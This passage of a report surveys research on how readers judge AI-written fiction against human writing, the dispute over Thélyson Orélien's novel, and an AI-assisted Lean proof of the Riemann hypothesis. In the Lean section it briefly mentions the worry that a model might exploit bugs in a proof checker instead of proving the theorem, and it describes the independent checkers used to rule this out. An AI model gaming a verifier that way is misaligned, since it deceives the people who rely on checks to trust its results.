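| Prompting alone, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompting alone, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because of how the study defines them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI's passage 58% of the time, the AI's odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the human's are 42/58, or 0.72. The study divides the AI's odds by the human's, which gives about 1.9. This is the square of the ordinary odds, so the way back to a percentage is through the square root:

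share choosing the AI = √OR / (1 + √OR)

The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, and 2.86 / 3.86 is 74%. Trained readers therefore chose the fine-tuned AI's style almost three times as often as the human's, not eight times. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the results for prompting alone as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for the humans, which is easy to misread. Trained readers chose the human passages about two and a half to three times as often as the AI passages.

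A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives another set of figures, based on which passage most of its three trained judges chose. By that measure, humans won 82.7% of the quality comparisons against prompted models, and fine-tuned AI won 62.2%. Majority voting enlarges any lead. If three independent readers each have a 73% chance of choosing the human, the human will win the vote about 82% of the time.

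Trained readers thought fine-tuned AI wrote better than trained writers, which is the most quoted of the main results but also the least certain. Their 58% preference for the AI on quality has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The evidence that they preferred its style is much stronger.

### Why fine-tuning helped

Chakrabarty and colleagues think fine-tuning worked by removing the habits that make AI prose recognizable, such as clichés, ornate description and needless explanation. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. With prompting alone, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage if Pangram gave it a high AI score, but general readers were not.

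To measure clichés, the researchers had Claude list them in each passage and kept those that two of the researchers separately confirmed. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward. This only partly supports the explanation, because the three stylistic features the researchers measured together accounted for about a quarter of the link. Most of what trained readers disliked in the prompted passages therefore remains unidentified. The weaker link after fine-tuning is also unsurprising, since nearly every passage then passed as human and the scores could vary little.

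Across the 30 authors, more training text made no visible difference to the quality of the AI's imitations. The researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami, while Tony Tulathimutte had written only two. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with $25,000 for the same number of words at the human writers' rate. The AI's raw text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel.

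### How far the result reaches

The fine-tuned models had trained on their author's collected books, while the writers had 20 excerpts and what they remembered from their own reading. This advantage may be why the AI's lead among trained readers was much larger for style than for quality. The writers were also working in somebody else's voice. Several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers, so they are a strong baseline for writers early in their careers. But the study did not test whether AI writes better than Han Kang or Atwood, because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online.

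All 90 fine-tuned pairs used only 30 AI passages. Before the judging, GPT-4o corrected their grammar and any awkward constructions, and the researchers regenerated the few that copied the original or left out part of the summary. The winning text was therefore not quite what the models first produced. This doesn't make the contest unfair, because a publisher could correct and regenerate passages too.

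A 450-word passage can show voice and rhythm but hardly any plot. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why nearly every attempt to prove that AI can write literature uses short excerpts and the imitation of particular people. Chakrabarty and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that voice has to hold up in longer works too, but concede that models of that generation could not sustain a long narrative alone. Those models date from 2024, so the results for prompting alone are a poor guide to what an unaided model can do now.

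Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. Kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, trained readers reached 0.67 and general readers 0.12. Trained readers mostly agreed on which passage was better, so the 58% reflects a slight preference for the AI's passages rather than indifference between passages of equal merit. General readers favoured the AI by a wider margin, but they agreed so little that their choices are weak evidence about which particular passages were good.

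Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that readers preferred the quality of the fine-tuned AI's writing for 28 of the 30 individual authors. These figures pool both groups of readers, and 21 of every 24 judgments came from general readers, so they mostly show what general readers liked.

### How the writers took it

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were the AI's. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at spotting AI writing. Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Many decided that the process and intention behind writing matter more than the quality of the result. This looks like a convenient change of standard, since it came just after they had lost, though some may always have cared about the process and had no reason to mention it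 while only people could write well.

Before the interviews, the researchers also showed each writer 15 pairs of passages, all of which the AI had won. In 10, the AI's passage had beaten the writer's own, and in five, the writer had chosen the AI's passage over a colleague's. The pairs came from both conditions. With prompting alone, trained readers had chosen the human passages almost three-quarters of the time, but the writers reviewed none of those pairs.

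### Tests open to the public

In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog. ChatGPT 5 wrote four of them, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, and the other four were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reports that readers were right about the origin of three stories, wrong about three and split on two. The AI stories were rated higher on average, and one of them got the highest rating. In a similar test two years earlier, the authors did better overall.

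About 3,000 people voted on the first story and 1,129 rated the last. Large numbers of voters can't make up for having only four stories on each side, because an AI story would come top half the time even if the AI and the authors were equally good. The authors also normally write long series of novels and had little practice with such short pieces. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* makes the harsher objection that most of the stories were atrocious, including two of the four human ones, and that the only competently written one was by a person.

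Lawrence chose very short fiction because he expected AI to do best there and wanted to find the point where people start to lose. In the post that launched the test, Lawrence (2025) describes reading an AI-written book that "wasn't terrible" page by page but was awful as a whole. He is sure that people would have won a novella contest, but he could not have persuaded enough people to read eight novellas. He accepts the result but dislikes it, writing "I hate that AI can do this". In PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the reporter, whose favourite author is Hobb, also dislikes the result.

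A New York Times quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson reached a much larger audience in March 2026. More than 86,000 people compared five pairs of short passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. The human writers included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. *I might not be human, after all* lists one pair as science writing and another as poetry.

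Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings, but the support is weak. *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude chose the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. Five pairs would be too few for a general claim even if a careful editor had picked them. A paragraph from a novel also relies on the pages before it, whereas the AI could write its version to stand alone.

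In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read doubts that these quizzes measure preference at all. He argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they guess from the style which passage is human and then prefer it. The Times quiz encouraged this by telling people who had preferred the human passages that they might be "a lucky guesser", according to *hot take problems with ai prose*. That phrase implies that they had been trying to identify the human writing.

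Read's main evidence is a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. Participants told AI poems from human ones with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to prefer the AI poems. Porter and Machery suggest that people found the AI's simpler poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

If Read is right, the preference for AI should disappear when readers don't suspect that AI is involved. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) comes close to testing this. Visitors to a library in northern Italy read three complete stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words, one by Alberto Moravia and two that GPT-4o had written in imitation of it. Farrell did not mention AI, though one reader guessed. The 18 people who rated all three gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 out of 10 and the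 AI stories 7.33 and 7.42. With so few readers, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the AI stories scored no lower than Moravia's among people who mostly weren't looking for AI, which Read's explanation would not predict.

### Trained and general taste

Human writers won most clearly in studies where experts were the judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes two from 2024. In one, six critics and other literary specialists ranked film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. In the other, writers, critics and literary agents assessed 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and the human stories met far more of the criteria for creativity. General readers, by contrast, preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, and synopses by a small fine-tuned model to those of average writers.

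These studies used different texts, writers and models, so the readers' expertise may not explain why their results differ. Marco and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of expertise by measuring 17 features of 1,471 texts and working out which best predicted each of 101 readers' ratings. The readers fell into two groups. One, mainly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions develop. But the data came from five earlier studies, each with only one kind of reader, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the texts they read.

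The study of 50 authors is better evidence on this point because trained and general readers judged the same pairs. When the AI was only prompted, trained readers preferred its writing for quality in 27% of their choices, compared with 57% for general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also collected the readers' reasons. General readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote more, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's perspective and what an image contributed. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. People judging quality did not see the original, and the complaint is fair if nobody had told the reader whose style it was.

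The disagreement is older than AI. A commenter on Read's newsletter recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without their authors' names. The students preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent.

General readers are the right judges of whether AI can win readers, because they buy most of the books. They don't need to agree with one another, since a publisher only needs enough of them to like each book. Trained readers are better placed to judge whether AI outperforms trained writers at their craft, at least on style, where they can compare the AI's writing with an original and have practice at noticing what makes the original distinctive.

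Trained readers' authority is less secure on quality. They may agree because they see the same merits or because the same few university programmes formed their taste, and their judgements can't be checked against later outcomes, unlike the clinicians' predictions in Meehl's dispute. But the trained readers were also the human writers, so a shared taste should have favoured the human passages. Their narrow preference for the fine-tuned passages is therefore harder to explain away than general readers' much larger one.

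### Whole stories and novels

Current models can write far longer fiction than those of 2024, but the main 2026 studies of this longer fiction did not ask readers to compare whole stories without knowing which were written by AI. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied how the stories were built. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write their own versions of 10,272 published short stories from the premises alone, averaging roughly 5,000 words. Another model recorded features of each story's construction, such as how often it jumps in time.

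A classifier that used only these features, and ignored style, separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on a measure that weights both kinds equally. The AI stories explained their themes too openly and had tidy, single-threaded plots. The human stories had more flashbacks, and their protagonists faced more morally ambiguous choices. GPT often used gossip to move a plot along, while events in Claude's stories escalated very little. The classifier did just as well after the researchers edited the AI stories' style.

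Fine-tuning might therefore remove the clichés from AI fiction but leave its plots just as tidy, although Russell and colleagues did not test models trained on a single author. They also did not test whether readers mind tidy plots. Many readers may want a tidy plot with a clear moral, and an unusual structure can be bad.

Current models' prose still has recognisable habits. In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* reported that frontier models detect AI writing about as well as Pangram does, and can name the company whose model wrote a given text. The models associated Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. Trained readers disliked such habits in the 2024 models, so they might well still prefer good human writers to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. That needs a new test.

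Opinions of individual AI stories are mixed. The company Hyperstition ran a contest for AI-written fiction in 2026. A critic's first impression, in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, was that the results were "not slop" but "not especially good", which the critic thought was also true of much human fiction. According to *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion posted by networked, the writer Gwern thought that many of the stories could be read as allegories about powerless chatbots and that most judges had missed this, though Gwern may have read too much into them. Hyperstition had earlier released 5,000 AI-generated novels, which *Machining Friction* describes as "not what you would call page-turning material".

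Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. The detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20% of the novels.

| | Share of books | Share of sales around launch |
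|---|---|---|
| No AI text detected | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to a quarter AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% |

Books with substantial AI text sold, on average, about half as many copies as books with none. They were also less likely to be hits, making up only 10% of the top-selling 5% of books. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and one of them sold 80,431 copies.

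Sales also depend on price, covers, promotion and an author's existing following, so they are a rough guide to quality. A book in the last row of the table could still be mostly human work. The detector may also have missed some of the best AI writing. In the study of 50 authors, 29 of the 30 fine-tuned passages went undetected, so a novel written the same way could easily have been counted as human.

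## How readers judge a text they are told a machine wrote

In blind comparisons, readers don't know who wrote which passage, but people who buy a novel usually know, or think they do. Researchers measure the effect of that knowledge with label experiments, in which they show people the same text and randomly tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Since the words are identical, any systematic difference in ratings comes from the label. Some of the labels have to be false, because if all AI stories carried an AI label, a low rating could be due to either the story or the label. When people rate a text lower because they believe AI wrote it, researchers call the drop the disclosure penalty.

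### Stories with true and false labels

In 2026 Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment on authorship labels in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that believing a person had written the story added about 3%.

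If the two effects on quality simply combine, and a human story with an AI label scores 100, the other scores would be roughly these:

| | Readers believe AI wrote it | Readers believe a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| AI story | 106 | 109 |

If the stories were labeled correctly, the AI story would still win by 106 to 103. But that lead depends on only three stories from each side, and three different human stories might have done better. The evidence for the label effect is stronger because people read the same stories under both labels.

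Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 other people one human and one AI story on the same theme and asked which was human. Participants chose correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. Experience with AI systems improved their accuracy, but familiarity with fiction did not. Most readers therefore have little besides the label to tell them who wrote a story, and will give the extra credit to whichever story is labeled as human.

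Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of the versions in English translation, including a sonnet and one in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the style. One group saw no authors' names, one saw the true names, and one saw the names swapped. The researchers gave 13 AI models the same task.

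| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Gap between reversed and true labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The 13.7 points reflect two changes at once, because reversing the labels gives the AI's passage the human label and takes it away from Queneau's. Averaged over the two groups, people chose the passage labeled as human-written about 57% of the time, while AI models chose it about 67% of the time.

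Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed people's prejudice against machine creativity during training. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's stories as well as their own, and the gap was 25.8 points. Developers increasingly use AI models to score writing, so a test that reveals the author to an AI judge could badly understate how well AI writes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

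The labels were also not quite fair, because one named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other named GPT-4. The bias in AI judges was about as large when Haverals and Martin changed the labels to "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", or praised the machine as "an award-winning AI". They did not test these other labels on people, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a famous name.

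### Sixteen attempts to explain or shrink the penalty

The largest set of label experiments is by Manav Raj, Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and Rob Seamans. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 of them, with 27,491 participants, on poems and stories that ChatGPT had written. Participants gave lower ratings when they believed an AI model had written the text or helped a person write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the university's business school.

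*Art-ificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), had instead reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect. The penalty is small enough to miss easily, and the novelty of ChatGPT, then only a few months old, may have offset it. Berg and his colleagues say they don't know whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

Much of the research looked for ways to remove the penalty. The researchers compared poetry with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They also told some participants more about what the AI could do, presented it as more human, or said that a person had been involved in the writing. A few variations seemed to reduce the penalty in one experiment each, such as writing about aliens instead of people, but PsyPost's *People consistently devalue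 creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that changing the story details did not consistently reduce it.

Human involvement might matter more to readers when the AI's part is small. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that disclosing AI help lowered ratings of both essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated new content.

### Comparing the effects

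The penalty appears in non-fiction too. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters compared rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. They couldn't tell human from AI texts without labels, but they favoured texts labelled human by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

Martin Abel and Reed Johnson measured what people did as well as what they said. They asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave the first half to more than 650 people, telling half of the readers that AI had written it and the others that Brown had. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, reports that people said they preferred human stories, but most would spend the same time and money to read this one whichever label it had.

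| Experiment | What people did | Advantage of a human label |
|---|---|---|
| Sears and Weisberg | Rated one story | About 3% |
| Raj, Berg and Seamans | Rated one poem or story | About 6% |
| Haverals and Martin | Chose between two passages | 13.7 points |
| *Human Bias in the Face of AI* | Compared non-fiction texts | More than 30% |
| Abel and Johnson | Spent time and money on a story | Little or none |

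The larger figures come from comparisons and the smaller ones from ratings, which may explain much of the difference. If 80 of 100 readers clearly prefer one of two passages and 20 think them equally good, a label with a very slight influence could decide the choice for all 20. Reversing the labels would then move the result by 20 points, though hardly anyone's opinion of either passage would have changed. Haverals and Martin's result for people corresponds to a standardized effect of 0.28, which is fairly small.

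A small penalty can decide whether AI fiction beats human fiction when readers know which is which. In the Queneau experiment, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages without labels, but true labels removed that lead. Sears and Weisberg found that AI fiction had a 6% lead in quality. A penalty of 6.2% would cancel that lead, while the 3% penalty they found would halve it. A model that improved by another 10% would keep a lead under either penalty. Abel and Johnson's result suggests that publishers may lose less from an honest label than ratings imply, though it comes from a single story.

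### Why the label matters

Readers might expect AI to write badly and use the label as a clue when they are unsure of a text's quality. This would be a form of algorithm aversion, and it would make sense for a reader who has seen a lot of poor AI text. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that the penalty should shrink when people learn that the AI is good, and the penalty persisted despite that kind of information in Raj, Berg and Seamans' experiments.

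There is better evidence that readers give credit for effort. In one of the 16 experiments, people rated the effort behind a story as well as its quality. After the researchers adjusted for perceived effort, the AI label was associated with slightly better ratings instead of worse ones. People may therefore have marked the story down because they thought nobody had worked hard on it. Perceived authenticity and emotional response also explained much of the penalty. However, people answered these questions after reading the story, and someone who dislikes a story for any reason may also say it took little effort and feels inauthentic. An experiment that varied the effort directly, for example by telling some readers that a person had spent three months revising the AI's drafts, would be more convincing.

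A third possibility is that readers want an author who has lived through something. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present, with a smaller effect for science fiction. The smaller effect fits this explanation, since human authors haven't lived through the events of science fiction either, but readers may also think that the genre suits a machine. If readers cared mainly about the author's experience, they should mind AI most when a narrator says "I", but Raj, Berg and Seamans found no consistent difference between first-person and third-person stories.

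All of these explanations assume that the AI label lowers ratings, but the human label could be raising them. To find out, researchers need a group that sees the text without a label. Zhang and Gosline included one in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, and found that people thought better of persuasive texts when they knew a human expert had written them, but no worse when they knew AI had. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels moved people's choices 7.5 points away from the AI's passage and reversed labels moved them 6.2 points towards it. Those results can't separate the effects of the two labels, because each pair had a human label on one passage and an AI label on the other.

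Favour towards human writers fits advertising copy, where few people have strong feelings about the author. It may fit fiction less well, because some readers object to AI books on principle. The poet and novelist Luke Kennard, responding to Sears and Weisberg's results, called AI an existential threat and complained that it relies on stolen texts and destructive data centres. A reader who agrees might mark down any story labelled as AI-written. Sears and Weisberg found that people with more positive views of AI rated stories with that label higher than sceptics did.

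### Whether readers are making a mistake

The penalty rests on the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and work behind it, which Il Foglio concludes is an aesthetic prejudice. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the reader is judging. The author's identity shouldn't affect a judgment of whether a passage is grammatical, clear or recognizably Cockney. Haverals and Martin also found that the same feature could count for a text under one label and against it under the other. That looks like a mistake, or at least like finding reasons for a verdict already reached.

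The label is a little informative even on the Queneau task. Queneau invented the exercises, so a reader who isn't sure what "Noble" style should sound like has some reason to trust his version.

The penalty is harder to call a mistake when people judge how moving or meaningful a story is. A condolence letter means less if the sender had a chatbot write it, even if it is better written, because part of its value is that the sender thought about the loss. Knowing who wrote a text can also help readers understand it. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people understood satire better when they knew what its author intended, and another study in which people found metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Some readers in the second study may have invented the extra meaning, but looking for what a writer meant is an ordinary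 part of reading.

Readers can reasonably care who wrote a text, but if they value it less because nobody meant it, they should say so rather than call it badly written. Rating scales for "quality" mix these two judgments. Weisberg takes a similar position. She thinks people should revise their view of what AI can write, but also that writing has purposes beyond the finished text, such as self-expression and reflection.

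Readers who care about the author also have more to lose from a false label. They may give unintended credit to an author who hides AI use, or wrongly suspect an author of using AI and deny them credit for their own work.

### The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel

French literary juries faced this problem in autumn 2026 with *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or die"), a first novel about migration. Its author, Thélyson Orélien, is a Haitian-Canadian writer who left Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. In early September the book won the Fnac prize and made the 16-novel long list for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award. Later that month an X account called "Balance ton Claude" accused Orélien of having AI write almost all of it. Reuters' *France's prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI* (2026) reports that the essayist Samuel Fitoussi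 later said he ran the account with others.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that Orélien denied the allegations, called the campaign racially motivated and an attempt to silence him, and promised a file proving that he had written the book. The Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list on 25 September. In a statement that appears in Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), the Academy said the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI.

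At that point, much of the evidence came from AI detectors. The detector Pangram gave a 100% probability that the novel contained some computer-generated text, which doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole book. Pangram's maker had no doubt that AI text was present, but acknowledged that statistical analysis always leaves some uncertainty.

News reports conflict on whether other detectors agreed. Two days before the Academy's decision, 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that detectors clearly contradicted one another. A month later, the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, said that everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). The two accounts may refer to different programs or different parts of the book. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because detectors that look for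 similar habits of style can all misjudge the same unusual writer.

Orélien's Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first stood by him. He said he had begun the novel in 2017 and finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. But Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* that Boréal could not verify the manuscript's history before it received the text on 12 September 2025. Even an early draft would not settle the matter, because an author can have AI rewrite a finished book years later.

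On 21 October Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. An outside analysis of the drafts had found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents", according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). Metadata is information that software stores in a file alongside the text. Boréal said this disproved his assurance that he had never used AI tools, but that it would probably never know how much AI had contributed. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) reports that Boréal won't reprint the novel.

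The metadata is better evidence than a detector's score because it doesn't depend on how the prose sounds. It can show that AI software handled a file, but not who composed the sentences in it. That distinction matters because Orélien has said he used AI for research, according to Dancey-Downs in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reports that the day after Boréal's announcement, he still insisted he had written the book himself. He has admitted to plagiarism in earlier work, which makes him less credible but isn't evidence that AI wrote this novel.

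The case resembles a label experiment because the text stayed the same but its supposed author changed after critics and juries had praised it. *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the novel had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks by 30 September, and that sales peaked after the accusations. The title comes from a remark that if the book is good, nobody cares how it was written. The sales fit Abel and Johnson's finding about money, but a scandal also sells books to people who are merely curious.

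The Academy said that its role is to honour literature written by humans. That rule about who may win doesn't depend on quality, and the Academy did not claim that the novel was bad. Many people also minded the suspected deception, which label experiments leave out because nobody in them accuses the author of lying. An author's experience matters most to readers in a book like this one, a novel about migration by someone who had to leave his country. Those readers lost what they came for if AI supplied the events, but they lost much less if Orélien supplied them and AI only polished the sentences.

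An accusation of AI use can also be wrong. Earlier in 2026 critics accused the Caribbean writer Jamir Nazir of using AI for a story that had won a regional Commonwealth prize. The organizers investigated, said they were satisfied that he hadn't used it, and made him the overall winner. Dancey-Downs compares such suspicion to a scarlet letter that authors can't easily remove, whether or not they used AI. The label experiments support that worry, because a false AI label can lower the ratings of human work too.

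### A prize for books written with AI

On the day Boréal dropped Orélien, three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction in French written by a person with an AI. It had no jury or declared prize money at the time, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026). Entrants also had to submit their prompts and explain their process. Entries closed on 30 November, and the organizers plan to announce a winner in mid-December. Dancey-Downs calls the prize a "dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organizing against machine-made novels and object that AI companies trained their models on stolen books.

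Literary prizes have accepted work written with AI for years, although the founders of one prize for books written with AI claim it is the first. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists several others, including Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award for short stories. In 2026 its organizers counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. The top prizewinner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another winner described working with AI as closer to "choosing" than to writing. Both stories count as AI-assisted, but readers who care about the author's effort would probably judge them very differently.

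## The Riemann hypothesis and the response of mathematicians

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Unlike the quality of a story, the validity of a proof can be checked by computer, and several independent programs confirmed this one within a day. Mathematicians have therefore argued less about whether the proof is correct than about what it is worth.

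Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves, become rarer among larger numbers, and a smooth formula estimates how many lie below any given point. The hypothesis limits how far the true count can stray from the estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error is less than about 1.1 million, which is close to the square root of a trillion.

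Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the larger its real part, the faster the ripple grows. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would allow errors in estimates of the number of primes up to x to grow roughly like x^0.8 instead of x^0.5.

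Hardly anyone expected the hypothesis to be false. As Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases, though that proves nothing about the rest. Mathematicians had also proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without the condition.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

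Howlett (2026) wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis in May 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude had already failed once to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result about the zeta function as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself.

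The eventual proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 such points. If each point is a tenfold zero, it counts ten times, so there can be at most 100. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound sharp enough to be useful. But multiplicity depends on something like differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

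In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. The ideas from the simplified setting led him and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links to count primes up to X, which means a million links for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this detail to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

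The proof is the work of an expert and a model together. The expert baseline was every mathematician who had tried since 1859, all of whom had failed, but the result doesn't show what Claude would have done without Alpöge. He had worked with it for months, although the final series of advances took less than six weeks. He also works for the company that sells Claude, which gives him a reason to overstate its contribution. Other AI results from the same autumn needed much less human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report that OpenAI obtained most of the results it released in October from a single prompt each.

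### Checking 17 million lines of code

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a fairly small program, the kernel, can check every step. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, answers all four.

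| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Alpöge used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
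| Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

A person has to judge only the first of these. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the statement in one line of code: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician who has never used Lean can confirm that this is the Riemann hypothesis.

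Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding faults in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit a fault instead of finding a proof. Breitner had just written a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. According to Sutherland, it checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

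### A proof nobody had read

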